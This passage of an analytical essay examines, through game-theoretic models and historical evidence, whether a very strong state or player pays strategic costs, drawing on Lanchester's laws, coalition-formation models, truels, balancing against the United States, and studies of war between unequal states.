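
dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA,

where A and B are the sizes of the two forces and a and b measure how deadly each soldier is. It follows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle, which gives Lanchester's *square law* its name. If the soldiers are equally good and the battle continues until one force is gone, the winner has √(A² − B²) soldiers left.

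Under the square law, an army of 1,250 loses 500 soldiers against 1,000 enemies. An army of 2,000 loses 268, one of 10,000 loses 50 and one of 100,000 loses 5. A larger army destroys its enemy sooner, so the enemy has less time to shoot. The winner's losses therefore approach zero as its superiority grows, both in absolute numbers and as a proportion of its army.

Now suppose that both sides fire blindly into an area where they know the enemy to be. Losses then depend on the number of enemies shooting and also on the number of friendly soldiers there to be hit:

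dA/dt = −bAB and dB/dt = −aAB.

This time aA − bB stays constant, which is the *linear law*. If the soldiers on both sides are equally good, the winner loses as many as the enemy had, so an army that beats 1,000 enemies loses 1,000 soldiers whether it started with 2,000 or 100,000. A larger army finishes the battle sooner but offers more targets, and the two effects cancel out. The same law holds for a series of duels between evenly matched fighters, because having more soldiers doesn't help either side within a duel.

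Under the linear law, a side that adds more soldiers loses a smaller fraction of its army but the same number of soldiers. Making each soldier deadlier reduces the number lost. If each of the winner's soldiers is ten times as deadly as an enemy soldier, the winner loses 100 soldiers instead of 1,000 in beating 1,000 enemies. A large state facing an enemy it can't see would therefore save more lives by improving its weapons than by enlarging its army.

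As a strong side grows, its losses shrink towards zero under the square law and stay fixed under the linear law. In Hirshleifer's production model with m equal to 1, they keep growing, roughly in proportion to the square root of the strong side's resources. In all three cases, the losses become a negligible fraction of what the strong side owns. Whether they become negligible to an agent that cares about absolute losses depends on the kind of fight.

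### When victory brings a lasting advantage

In most contest models, fighting is fiercest between equals and less intense when one side is much stronger. Mehlum and Moene (2006), in *Fighting Against the Odds*, showed that this can reverse when the winner gains an advantage in the next fight. A government, for instance, controls the army and the police, which help it defeat the next challenger. The larger this advantage, the more there is to gain from winning now, since one victory may secure the next. Both sides may then fight harder as their strengths become more unequal, and a one-sided struggle can be long and severe.

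In a simple version of this, the fixed-prize contest, two sides fight repeatedly for a prize of 1. The winner of each fight becomes the incumbent and has a skill advantage of λ in the next one. Each side values a payoff in the next round at 90 percent of the same payoff now. The stake in each fight is the prize plus the value of being the incumbent rather than the challenger in the next fight.

| Incumbent's skill advantage | Stake in each fight | Effort by each side | Incumbent's expected total payoff |
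|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 1.00 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 1.82 | 0.34 | 2.05 |
| 10 | 3.79 | 0.31 | 3.42 |
| 100 | 8.49 | 0.08 | 8.33 |

An incumbent with a threefold advantage is worse off than one with no advantage. It wins three fights in four, but each fight takes more effort, and a defeat leaves it facing a new incumbent with the same threefold advantage. It needs an advantage of about 5.7 to 1 before it does better than an incumbent with none. At 100 to 1, the challenger makes almost no effort, and the incumbent's payoff is not far below 10, the payoff from winning every fight forever without effort.

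In *Unequal power and the dynamics of rivalry*, Mehlum and Moene (2016) find a related result in a fuller model of incumbents and challengers. Being able to fight with fewer resources can reduce a side's payoff, and they describe such power as self-defeating.

A strong agent's advantage gives challengers much more to fight for if it belongs to the agent's position rather than to the agent. For example, a palace guard will serve whoever occupies the palace, so a usurper gains everything that made the old ruler strong. If the ruler's strength were personal skill, which nobody could capture, a usurper would gain only the throne.

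## Coalitions against the strongest

In most two-sided contests, a side that is already well ahead doesn't hurt itself by growing stronger. A third player changes this because it can choose which side to join. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models that choice. In the model, a player can end up with nothing because it gained power.

### How a ruling coalition forms

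Each player has an amount of power, which might represent soldiers, loyal officials or votes. Players' power adds up, so players with 3 and 4 units have 7 together. In the version used here, the players who end up in control divide a prize worth 1, such as a country's revenue, in proportion to their power.

A coalition can eliminate everyone else if it holds more than a share α of the remaining players' total power. If α is ½, it needs a simple majority of that power. Eliminated players get nothing, and their power disappears with them.

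Nobody can make a binding promise not to eliminate an ally later, because no court or constitution would enforce it. A player invited to join a plot therefore has to consider what the other plotters will do next. In the model, a coalition lasts only if no smaller group within it could both defeat the rest and last. Which coalitions last can be worked out by starting with the smallest, so the rule is not circular.

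A coalition of one always lasts, because it has no other member to betray it. With α at ½, a coalition of two lasts only if both members are exactly equally strong. Otherwise, the stronger one holds a majority and eliminates the weaker.

A coalition of three can last because its members know that a coalition of two would not. For example, if three players have powers 3, 4 and 5, none has a majority alone. Any two could eliminate the third, but the stronger of the two would then eliminate the weaker. The weaker player foresees this and refuses to join the plot, so all three stay. If the powers were 3, 4 and 8 instead, the strongest player would have a majority and would take over.

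If several coalitions could win and would last, the one with the least total power becomes the *ruling coalition*, since its members divide the prize with the least competition. If no smaller coalition qualifies, everyone stays. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that a game in which players propose coalitions and vote on them leads to the same result.

When players are nearly equal and α is ½, the only possible sizes for a ruling coalition are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. Groups of four, five or six shrink to three. A group of seven holds together because three members are too few to beat the other four, and any four, five or six members who could win would later shrink to three.

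A fourth player with 10 units would be stronger than each of the players with 3, 4 and 5, but would have less than half of the total of 22. It would also be stronger than any two of the others combined, so nobody would join it, because if two of them helped it eliminate the third, it could then eliminate them both. The other three, with 12 units between them, would form a lasting coalition and eliminate the strongest player. Acemoglu and colleagues find more generally that the strongest player ends up in the ruling coalition only if it can win alone or is weak enough to be a safe ally.

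They give the Soviet Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, as an example of politics without enforceable promises. The fall of Lavrentiy Beria in 1953 fits the model well. After Stalin died in March, Beria controlled the security police and was arguably the most dangerous man in the leadership. Khrushchev, Malenkov and others had little reason to trust one another, but they arrested Beria in June, and he was dead by the end of the year. The winning coalition was less stable than the model would suggest. By the summer of 1957 Khrushchev had pushed out Malenkov and several others, though by then his own power had grown greatly.

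### What happens as the fourth player grows

Suppose the other three players still have 3, 4 and 5 units, α is ½, and the fourth player has x units. Excluding exact ties, the definition of a ruling coalition gives the following results.

| Fourth player's power, x | Ruling coalition | Fourth player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | The players with 3, 4 and 5 | 0 |
| Between 1 and 5 | The players with 3, 4 and x | x/(7 + x), rising from 0.125 to about 0.42 |
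| Between 5 and 12 | The players with 3, 4 and 5 | 0 |
| Above 12 | The fourth player alone | 1 |

With less than 1 unit, the fourth player is too weak to be a useful ally. If it joined the players with 3 and 4 units, the player with 4 would be stronger than the other two combined and would eliminate them both. With between 1 and 5 units, the fourth player is strong enough to prevent this, and the players with 3 and 4 prefer it to the player with 5 because it takes a smaller share of the prize.

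The preference reverses at 5 units. If a player grows from 4.9 to 5.1 units, its payoff falls from 0.41 to 0, because the player with 5 is now the smaller ally. Up to 9 units, the fourth player could still belong to some coalition of three that would last, but any such coalition would have more than 12 units in total, so its other members would do better without the fourth player. Above 9 units, no coalition of three that includes the fourth player would last.

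Above 12 units, the fourth player has a majority by itself. Its guaranteed payoff jumps from 0 to 1, the most any player can have, so further growth can't hurt it. The threshold claim is exactly true here, and the superiority required is fairly modest. The fourth player needs only slightly more power than the other three combined, which is just over 2.4 times as much as the strongest of them. With more rivals, it would need a much larger lead over each one. Against twenty players with 5 units each, it would need more than 100 units.

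A player that grows gradually from 4 units to 13 also has to pass through the range in which the others want to eliminate it, and it may not survive that long.

### When a bare majority is not enough

Eliminating someone often takes more than a bare majority, for example when defenders have walls, mountains or nuclear weapons. A higher α represents this. If the others have S units in total, the fourth player can win alone when x > α(x + S), which is the same as

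x > α/(1 − α) × S.

With S at 12, the threshold is 12 for a simple majority, 24 if α is ⅔ and 108 if α is 0.9.

It would be natural to assume that the range in which the others eliminate the fourth player now extends up to 24 or 108. In fact it shrinks, because the same rule also restrains the others. They can win without the fourth player only if

x < (1 − α)/α × S,

which is 6 units if α is ⅔ and about 1.3 if α is 0.9. When α is ⅔ and x is between 6 and 24, every coalition able to win includes the fourth player. It cannot rule alone, but nobody can get rid of it either.

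Growth can still lower the fourth player's payoff. With 9.5 units, it rules with the player who has 5 and gets a payoff of about 0.66. With 10.5 units, it would hold more than two thirds of that pair's power, so its partner could no longer trust it. It has to rule with the players who have 3 and 4 units instead, and its payoff falls to 0.60. Similar drops occur at 14, 16 and 18 units, as other coalitions become unsafe for its partners, but none is larger than 0.08. Under a simple majority, the player lost everything when it outgrew its allies. The strategic cost of being the strongest but not yet dominant is therefore much smaller when attackers need a large advantage.

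### States that can buy safety

Unlike the players in this model, states sometimes save themselves by giving something up. In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) imagine a world with no outside authority to enforce agreements, where each state wants as much as possible of one divisible resource that also determines who would win a war. They show that a balance of power can preserve every state in at least one world of this kind, which they compare to the frictionless planes of introductory physics.

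In such models, a state with more than half of all resources can conquer everyone else. A state with exactly half can neither conquer the others nor be conquered by them, so nobody will willingly help it grow. A threatened state can therefore save itself by giving one of its attackers enough resources to bring that attacker up to half. The attacker then has nothing more to gain from the alliance, since its partners won't help it become strong enough to conquer them.

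In the earlier example of states with 3, 4, 5 and 10 units, if the three smaller states threaten the largest, it can give 6 units to the state with 5. That state then has 11 of the 22 units and drops out of the attack. The largest state survives with 4 units, which is a large loss but better than elimination.

The strongest state, with 10 units, may even benefit from its size. If others threaten the state with 3 units first, that state can raise the strongest to 11 by giving it one unit, but it doesn't have enough units to raise any other state to 11. The strongest state might therefore end up with 4 units or 11, depending on who makes the first threat. Its position is much less hopeless than that of the player with 10 units in the ruling-coalition model.

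Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, used a rival model and found that systems of two to five states can be stable even when one state's gain is always another's loss. In *The Balance of Power* (1989), Ordeshook, Niou and Rose call a system stable if no state is in danger of losing its sovereignty. They call its resources stable if wealth and power shift only because some economies grow faster than others. A system in which the largest state gives up 6 of its 10 units to secure peace meets the first definition but not the second. A state that wants resources as well as survival can therefore still lose a lot by being strong, even in a stable system.

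### The three-way duel

Rivals can gang up on the strongest player without agreeing to an alliance. Game theorists study this with the *truel*, a duel between three people. Each player has an accuracy, the chance of hitting their target, and wants to be the only survivor.

Toral and Amengual's *Distribution of winners in truel games* analyses a version of the truel, a three-person duel, in which chance decides who shoots next. Each player does best to aim at the more accurate opponent, because a hit then leaves only the less accurate one. The two weaker players therefore both aim at the most accurate player. If the accuracies are 1, 0.8 and 0.5, the players win 29, 35 and 36 percent of the time respectively, so the most accurate player is the most likely to die.

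If a, b and c are the accuracies from best to worst, the best shot's chance of winning is

a² / ((a + c)(a + b + c)).

This chance rises with a, so the best shooter gains from further practice. Improvement hurts a player when it takes them past an opponent. The table applies Toral and Amengual's formulas to one player who gradually improves, first against two good rivals and then against two poor ones.

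| The improving player's accuracy | Chance of winning against rivals with 0.8 and 0.5 | Chance of winning against rivals with 0.4 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Just below the worse rival's | 45% | 42% |
| Just above the worse rival's | 28% | 25% |
| Just below the better rival's | 38% | 40% |
| Just above the better rival's | 23% | 27% |
| Perfect | 29% | 52% |

Against the good rivals, the improving player never again wins as often as it did when it was slightly worse than both of them. Against the poor rivals, a large enough lead ends the disadvantage of being the strongest. The player passes its earlier best of 42 percent at an accuracy of about 0.69, roughly 1.7 times that of the better rival. With perfect accuracy it wins 52 percent of the time, while the other two win 25 and 23 percent.

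Accuracy can't rise above 1, so a truelist with good opponents can't become overwhelmingly superior by aiming better, but could by shooting more often. In this version, having ten times as many turns has the same effect as being ten times as accurate. Against rivals with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.5, a truelist who never misses wins about 84 percent of the time with ten times as many turns as either rival, and about 98 percent with a hundred times as many. The chance of winning approaches certainty gradually, without the sudden jump that occurs in the ruling-coalition model.

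The order of shooting also matters. Suppose the players take turns, with the worst shot going first and the best last. If the accuracies are 1, 0.8 and 0.5, the worst shot's best strategy is to miss on purpose while all three are alive and let the other two fight. That player then wins 54 percent of the time, and the perfect shot wins only 10 percent. If the accuracies are 1, 0.4 and 0.2, the worst shot still misses on purpose, but the perfect shot wins 48 percent of the time, more than either of the others. So a big enough lead protects the best shot even when it shoots last.

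Truels between players of similar skill may also exaggerate how often the best shooter suffers. Toral and Amengual calculated the results of a large competition between players with randomly chosen accuracies. The most accurate players win most often overall when chance decides who shoots, but when the worst player shoots first, the most frequent winners have an accuracy of about 0.57.

In another truel, from *Static Nuel Games with Terminal Payoff* (2024), both opponents are perfect shots, and the third player's chance of winning falls steadily as its own accuracy rises from 0.5 to 1. Becoming stronger can therefore hurt a player that is still the weakest of the three. The same paper includes a four-player game in which some players do best by shooting at the weakest opponent rather than the strongest.

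*Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* summarizes earlier work as finding that the weakest player has the best chance of surviving unless the players' accuracies are "dramatically different". It then describes an exception in which the two best shots act before the worst one, hold their fire, and leave the worst shot to attack one of them. In this equilibrium, the strongest player is most likely to survive. But the same game has other equilibria, including the familiar one in which the two best shots aim at each other, so the strongest player can't count on this outcome.

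### What the rivals need in order to win

The ruling-coalition model assumes that allies' powers add up, but real allies may have incompatible equipment, quarrelling commanders or different aims. If the three players with 12 units fight only as well as a single player with 9, the fourth player needs only 9 units to beat them.

The allies also have to fight at the same time. Under Lanchester's square law, in which soldiers aim at enemies they can see, allies with strengths of 3, 4 and 5 can together hold off any opponent weaker than 12. If the fourth player, with strength x, fights them one at a time instead, its strength after the three battles is √(x² − 3² − 4² − 5²), so it wins all of them if x is greater than √50, or about 7.1. Fighting together is therefore worth almost 5 units of power to these allies, about as much as their strongest member.

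Each rival may prefer to let the others fight, or may take a bribe to stay out. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) studies groups that repeatedly divide a sum of money. Some members are *veto players*, without whom no coalition can win. If every winning coalition that needs all its members can make secret payments, the veto players get all the money in every round, however patient the others are, because secret payments undermine any attempt to share more equally.

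The fourth player has this kind of veto when α is ⅔ and it has between 6 and 24 units. If secret payments had the same effect there, it could take nearly everything long before it could win alone. The assumption about how much the players can cooperate is therefore crucial. Bossert, Kilgour and Brams (2000) make a similar point about truels, where theories that allow binding cooperation give dramatically different results from those that don't.

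The simple calculation also leaves out the damage from fighting, which in reality destroys some of the prize. Suppose the fourth player has 10 units, and the prize would otherwise be divided among all four players. Eliminating the fourth player would raise the other three's combined share from 12/22 to 1. If the fight destroys more than 10/22 of the prize, or about 45 percent, they would do better to leave the fourth player alone.

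In general, the three allies gain from the fight only if it destroys less than x/(12 + x) of the prize. This fraction rises with x, so for the same damage, they have more reason to attack a stronger player. But it stays below one half while x is below 12. A player that could reliably destroy half the prize before losing would therefore be safe from this coalition throughout the dangerous range, even though it couldn't win.

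Finally, the players have to know how strong everyone is. Suppose the fourth player has 8 units but the others believe it has 4.5. The players with 3 and 4 units accept it as a safe ally and help it eliminate the player with 5. The fourth player then has more power than its two allies combined and eliminates them as well. Hiding its strength lowers the threshold for ruling alone from 12 units to 7. The opposite mistake is just as serious for a player that has 4.5 units but appears to have 8, since the others will eliminate it even though it would have been a safe ally.

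The Politburo of the 1920s is probably a case of hidden strength. Zinoviev and Kamenev joined Stalin against Trotsky, whom they saw as the greater danger. Stalin's control over party appointments looked like dull administrative work, and many of his colleagues underestimated how much power it gave him. Once Trotsky was isolated, Stalin turned on Zinoviev and Kamenev with Bukharin's help, and then on Bukharin.

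## What history and experiments show about unequal rivals

In the ruling-coalition model, three players eliminate a fourth that has outgrown each of them, and the fourth is safe again only once it outweighs all three together. Real states have to trust their allies, pay for their armies and agree on who will take the risks, so they may give up on checking a strong rival long before it reaches that point. The historical record gives some idea of whether they do, and of whether wars happen mainly between near-equals. These two questions can have different answers, because a state that no alliance dares to oppose may still fight many small wars.

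### A threshold for balancing

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the United States no longer had a rival of its own size. The other major powers did not combine against it, although many scholars had expected them to. To explain this, Brooks and Wohlforth (2008) argue in *World Out of Balance* that as power becomes concentrated in one state, other states balance against it more, but only up to a threshold. Beyond that point, they argue, other states balance less, and the outside pressures that usually restrain a leading state become "generally inoperative".

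In 2006 the United States produced 27.5 percent of the world's output and accounted for 46 percent of its military spending, including 66 percent of military spending by the seven major powers. Two years earlier it had spent more than six times as much on military research as Germany, Japan, France and Britain combined. Earlier leading powers were strong in some areas and weak in others. Britain had the strongest navy at the height of its empire, but France and Russia each spent more on their armed forces. The United States led in all these areas while spending only about 4 percent of its output on its military, compared with nearly 10 percent at the peak of the Cold War.

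Other states behaved as if they had accepted this. Between 1991 and 2006 the American share of major-power military spending rose from 47 to 66 percent. No hostile alliance formed, and the main change in the world's alliances was that American-led NATO took in new members.

Brooks and Wohlforth give several reasons why other states find it hard to check the United States. An alliance against the leader benefits every other state, including those that contribute nothing, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. The further ahead the leader is, the larger and better coordinated the alliance has to be. Arming alone is no easier. Matching American weapons and the industry behind them would take decades, and many possible rivals had built their forces expecting to fight alongside the United States. The other major powers are also close to one another and far from the United States. If one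 of them armed heavily, its neighbours would be alarmed long before the United States was in any danger, and they might turn to the United States for help.

China's experience in the 1990s illustrates the last point. According to Avery Goldstein, a specialist on Chinese foreign policy whom Brooks and Wohlforth quote, China was still far behind when its growth began to worry Southeast Asia and prompt talk of a "China threat" in the United States. Washington updated its alliances with Japan and Australia, and China's leaders then chose to avoid any direct challenge. The rising state bore this strategic cost of power rather than the dominant one, as the weaker side did in Ewerhart's model of insurgency.

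In 2006, the United States had 66 percent of the seven major powers' military spending, which passed the simple-majority threshold of the ruling-coalition model, but only 46 percent of their economic output, which did not. It was probably safe from the forces that the other six already had. It would have been less safe from the forces they could have built over 20 years if they had pooled their economies, although most of them were American allies and had no wish to try. The European Union alone had a larger economy than the United States, but each of its 27 members could veto its defence policy.

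The threshold for balancing therefore depends partly on how badly rivals cooperate, and may also depend partly on geography. Two oceans would give the United States some protection even if its lead were much smaller, and other states might have reacted very differently to a country with the same lead in the middle of Europe.

### Land powers and sea powers

European history supports that suspicion. Levy and Thompson's *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007) summarizes their earlier research on European alliances from 1495 to 1999. Great powers regularly balanced against land powers that came close to dominating the continent, but not against weaker leading land powers or sea powers that threatened to dominate the wider world.

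A later study, *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (Levy and Thompson 2010), looked more closely at the global maritime system over the past five centuries. When power in this system was more concentrated, alliances against the leading sea power were fewer and smaller. States also allied with the leader more often than against it, and in larger groups. One exception was the American Revolutionary War, when France, Spain and the Dutch Republic all fought Britain. At the time, the French and Spanish fleets together were a match for the British one. No such alliance formed after 1815, when Britain's navy was far ahead of every other.

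This pattern is consistent with a power having passed a threshold, but Levy and Thompson explain it differently. Other great powers have less to fear from sea powers, which mostly want access to markets rather than their rivals' territory, and whose navies can blockade a port but can't occupy a capital.

The two explanations make different predictions. If sea powers are simply less threatening, balancing against them should be rare whether they are slightly or far ahead. If there is a threshold, balancing should become more common as the leader grows and then drop. At sea, balancing declined as power became more concentrated, which the first explanation doesn't predict by itself. But a stronger navy may also keep trade routes safer, which would give other states more reason to side with its owner. In Europe, balancing became more common as the leading land power grew, but none dominated the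 continent long enough to show whether it would then have dropped.

Napoleon came closest to overwhelming superiority, and scholars disagree about what his case shows. *Balancing, Stability, and War* (Rosecrance and Lo, 1996) argues that states balanced against the Soviet Union but not against Napoleon, although he was at least as great a threat to the international system. Prussia stayed out of the war of 1805 and fought France the following year, after Napoleon had beaten Austria. Prussia and Austria both supplied troops for his invasion of Russia in 1812, then turned on him in 1813, after he had lost most of that army. This looks like a threshold effect, since the weaker states submitted while he seemed unbeatable and attacked when he no longer did. But it also looks like a failure to cooperate, which let Napoleon defeat his enemies one at a time. His advantage over all of them combined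 was never overwhelming.

The United States resembles both a sea power and a land power. It has the world's leading navy and is separated from its main rivals by an ocean, but it can also land an army on another continent and overthrow a government. The lack of an alliance against it is therefore consistent with a threshold of superiority above which rivals don't form one, with the nature of sea power, or with some mixture of the two.

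### Balancing late, or by other means

Some critics reply that states did balance against the United States, but without forming military alliances. *Soft balancing* means using diplomacy, international institutions and international law to hinder the leader. *Economic prebalancing* means closing the gap in wealth and technology first and postponing the arms race until it can be won. Brooks and Wohlforth tested soft balancing against other explanations and concluded that the supposed examples had more ordinary motives. Russia and China, for instance, became partners mainly because of trade and the security of their own region.

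Prebalancing is harder to test because a state that wants to overtake the leader in 30 years and a state that only wants to be rich will both build factories and universities. China's growing military power since 2008 fits the theory, but almost any other use of its new wealth would fit too.

Simms (2011) summarizes several more replies from a symposium on the book in *Introduction*. Christopher Layne thought that American dominance was already ending because the United States had taken on more commitments than its resources could support. Erik Voeten accepted that no state was balancing against the United States, but pointed out that the end of the Cold War had freed other states too. In the early 1980s, the West German chancellor Helmut Kohl supported the deployment of American missiles although most voters wanted to postpone it. Two decades later, Gerhard Schröder could campaign against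 the invasion of Iraq without worrying about a Soviet threat.

Counting alliances would miss one cost that follows from Voeten's argument. When a leading state's only serious rival collapses, the leader has more power relative to everyone else, but its allies need it less. If they then help it less, it loses some of their support because of its success, even though nobody has armed against it. That loss may well be smaller than the gain from no longer facing a superpower.

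By 2015 there were also signs that balancing had only been delayed. A *Book review* published that year on the political scientist Oliver Stuenkel's website points to Russia's annexation of Crimea, the joint opposition of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa to Western sanctions, and China's construction of islands in the South China Sea. It also mentions new international institutions without American members, but treats them as more doubtful evidence. Crimea and the islands are the best evidence that other states were willing to challenge American influence, though both challenges took place close to the challengers' own territory, where the American lead was smallest.

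The American lead has shrunk since 2006. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the American share of world military spending fell from 46 percent in 2006 to 37 percent in 2024, while China's rose from 4 to 12 percent. Over the same period, China's economy grew from about a fifth of the size of the American economy to nearly two thirds at market exchange rates.

Brooks and Wohlforth argued in their 2023 essay *The Myth of Multipolarity* that the United States was still safely ahead of China and far ahead of everyone else. Critics answered that a state doesn't have to equal the leader to be a great power. The Soviet Union, for example, never caught up with American technology but shaped American policy for 40 years. They added that the United States was now struggling to meet its commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at once, and was recruiting India and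 Japan to help against China.

This dispute matters for the threshold claim because nobody has said exactly where the threshold is. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) describes a unipolar system as one in which a single state is unambiguously in a class by itself in every important kind of capability. This definition is reasonable but leaves room for judgement. If China is now balancing against the United States, supporters of the threshold can say the American lead has fallen below it, and critics can say it never existed. Someone would have to name the level in advance to settle the matter.

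### What one dominant state can show

Ikenberry and colleagues call the American position unprecedented in the modern era, which makes it a sample of one. Even if we generously count each of the three decades after 1991 as an independent trial, and assume that no balancing alliance formed in any of them, the evidence is limited. If the true chance of such an alliance were 63 percent per decade, three decades without one would still occur about 5 percent of the time. The record rules out the view that balancing against a dominant state is quick and certain, but it is compatible with a wide range of others.

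The American case also differs from earlier ones in ways unrelated to the size of its lead. Nuclear weapons make allies less urgent for a state, and trade and democracy may have made leaders less afraid of conquest. Brooks and Wohlforth leave these changes out of their argument to show that the distribution of power alone would be enough to prevent balancing. But the United States has never been dominant in a world without these changes, so we can't tell from history whether they or its lead prevented balancing.

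Brooks and Wohlforth cite a study of eight international systems, covering more than 2,000 years, in which states repeatedly failed to balance because each left the effort to others. In ancient China, for example, several alliances against Qin broke up, and between 230 and 221 BC Qin conquered its six remaining rivals one after another. Such cases show that a state can sometimes become dominant without beating all its rivals at once. They are weaker evidence on whether a dominant state loses anything by growing further, since Qin had no comparable rivals left.

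Even the United States at its peak did not have overwhelming superiority in the strict sense. Monteiro (2011), in *Unrest Assured*, lists eight other nuclear powers, from Russia to North Korea, that could deter it from an all-out attack. Any of them might lose a war and still greatly affect the outcome. Monteiro adds that if the leading state could control every other state's behavior abroad, the system would be a hierarchy and his theory of unipolar politics would no longer apply. The American record is thus evidence about a state that was closer to overwhelming superiority than to parity but had not reached it.

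### Wars between unequal states

Scholars have long held two opposite views about which balance of strength is most dangerous. As Quinn and Wilkenfeld explain in *Power Play*, in power-transition theory, war is most likely when a challenger's power approaches or begins to exceed its opponent's. In balance-of-power theory, equality makes war less likely, because neither side can be confident of winning and both are more careful. *Power, Parity, and Place (2025)* reports that researchers still haven't agreed on which is right.

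One reason is that strength depends on where the fight takes place. The economist Kenneth Boulding called the decline of a state's power with distance the *loss-of-strength gradient*. Suppose a state has 10 units of strength at home and loses half of what remains with every 3,000 kilometres. Against a rival with 3 units, it would have a lead of more than three to one at its own border, but the two would be about equal 5,200 kilometres away. A state can therefore be overwhelmingly superior near home and roughly equal to its rival off a distant coast, a difference that a single figure for its national power would not show.

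A second difficulty is that when one country in a pair grows, the gap between them may widen, but their total power also increases. *Gravitating toward War* (Hegre 2008) separates these effects with a model named after the law of gravity, in which the risk of conflict between two countries rises with their size and falls with the distance between them. Larger countries have more interests abroad and more means of fighting for them. Hegre found that, after accounting for size, unequal pairs fought less, but that added power raised the risk of conflict more than added inequality lowered it. A country that grew while its rival did not was therefore more likely to end up in a conflict.

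An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the risk of fighting is proportional to the product of two countries' strengths, divided by the square root of the ratio of the stronger to the weaker. With strengths of 4 and 2, the risk is 8/√2, or about 5.7. If the stronger country doubles its strength to 8, the product and the ratio both double, and the risk rises to 16/√4, or 8. The pair is now more unequal and about 40 percent more likely to fight.

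In *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, Gibler (2017) doubts that parity matters much. New states tend to appear in clusters, as when an empire breaks up, so neighbours often start out at similar levels of development and stay that way. They also start out with unsettled borders and other reasons to quarrel. When Gibler controlled for the conditions under which states had entered the international system, the link between parity and military disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappeared. Gibler also found no link between parity and wars in that period, and credits a colleague, Marc Hutchison, with observing that most wars are between unequal states or coalitions.

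Monteiro argues that a world with a single great power is especially prone to some kinds of war. He counts in *great-power years*, so ten years with two great powers count as twenty.

| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two great powers, 1946–1989 | One great power, 1990–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Share of those years at war | 18% | 16% | 59% |
| Wars per 100 great-power years | 4.2 | 3.4 | 18.2 |

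Monteiro's explanation concerns weak states that have no protector. During the Cold War, a small state that quarrelled with one superpower could often turn to the other, and the danger of a much larger war made both superpowers more cautious. After 1991 such a state was on its own. It couldn't be sure that the United States would be content with the existing order, because nothing forced Washington to be. Some weak states sought stronger weapons, which the United States might go to war to prevent. Others tried to make small changes in their own favour without knowing how much Washington would tolerate. Monteiro argues that submitting is not always less harmful to a weak state than resisting, so some will resist even when they are almost certain to lose a war.

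The 59 percent covers only the United States, while the earlier columns average over all the great powers, including those that seldom fought. The United States fought in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and in Vietnam from 1965 to 1973, which is 13 of the 44 years in the middle period, or 30 percent. By that comparison, its share of years at war roughly doubled instead of rising nearly fourfold. Of its 13 years at war after 1989, 11 came in one unbroken stretch that began with the invasion of Afghanistan in 2001. Between 1990 and 2000 it was at war in only two of eleven years, or 18 percent, the same as the average great power before 1945.

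The figures still refute the idea that a dominant state has nobody left to fight, but they don't show that the United States would have been better off with less power. Although some of these wars may have been strategic costs of power, a strong state also fights more wars because it can choose to. The failure of its threats against weaker states raises separate questions about how useful its power is.

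### Why a much stronger side might prefer to fight

If both sides know who would win, they could agree on a settlement that reflects the likely outcome and avoid the losses of war. In *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-front Investments*, Schaller and Skaperdas (2019) offer a reason a much stronger side might refuse. They note that every foreign war the United States had fought since its invasion of Grenada in 1983 was against a vastly weaker enemy, and cite evidence that groups of chimpanzees and human hunter-gatherers attack only when they have overwhelming superiority.

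In their model, two sides compete for a prize. Each first invests in preparation, K, such as weapons or military bases. If they fight, each then adds further effort, L, such as soldiers and fuel. Total effort is R = K^α × L, where α measures how important preparation is, and side 1 wins with probability

εR1 / (εR1 + R2).

The number ε is side 1's advantage. If the two sides bargain instead, they save the cost of L but have already paid for K. They divide the prize so that each gains the same amount compared with fighting.

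When α is ½ and both sides face the same costs, they invest equally in preparation if they expect to bargain, because each extra weapon improves its owner's terms even if nobody fires it. Side 1's share of the prize is then ε/(1 + ε). If they expect to fight, the weaker side invests much less because it sees little point in preparing for a war it expects to lose. This raises side 1's chance of winning to ε²/(1 + ε²). With a threefold advantage, side 1 would get 75 percent of the prize by bargaining but would win a war 90 percent of the time.

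The following table gives each side's payoff after all its costs, for a prize worth 100.

| Stronger side's advantage, ε | Stronger side, bargaining | Stronger side, fighting | Weaker side, bargaining | Weaker side, fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal) | 37.5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 55.6 | 51.2 | 22.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 65.6 | 72.9 | 15.6 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 86.8 | 97.1 | 5.0 | Almost 0 |

Equally matched rivals both do much better by bargaining. Once the advantage passes about 2.3 to 1, the stronger side would rather fight. It has to commit to fighting before the weaker side prepares, because once the preparations were complete, both sides would gain from a settlement.

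The model therefore predicts war between unequal sides without any strategic cost to the stronger side. The stronger side's payoff rises with its advantage whether the two sides bargain or fight, and the weaker side bears the loss when bargaining ends. A historical record with many wars between strong and weak states is compatible with the threshold claim.

The calculation leaves out the destruction that war causes. If war also destroyed more than about a fifth of the prize, the stronger side in this example would prefer to bargain however great its advantage. The choice also depends on the bargaining rule. Schaller and Skaperdas find that if the weaker side can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, the stronger side almost always prefers to fight, because the terms don't reflect its strength.

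Three groups of researchers have tested in the laboratory whether inequality causes conflict, though none tested this mechanism. Schaller and Skaperdas summarize the results. Sieberg and colleagues (2013) had pairs of people take turns making offers, with fixed and sometimes unequal chances of winning a fight if they failed to agree. The subjects fought more often than theory predicted, but greater inequality did not make them fight more.

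In *When Parity Promotes Peace*, Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields (2013) replaced bargaining with a fair coin flip that both sides could accept instead of fighting a contest. In the fixed-prize contest with unequal skill, a player whose advantage exceeds about 2.4 to 1 expects to gain more than half the prize by fighting, so it should refuse the coin flip. Inequality led to somewhat more conflict in the experiment, but less than the theory predicted, so some strong players accepted a worse deal than they could have expected from a fight.

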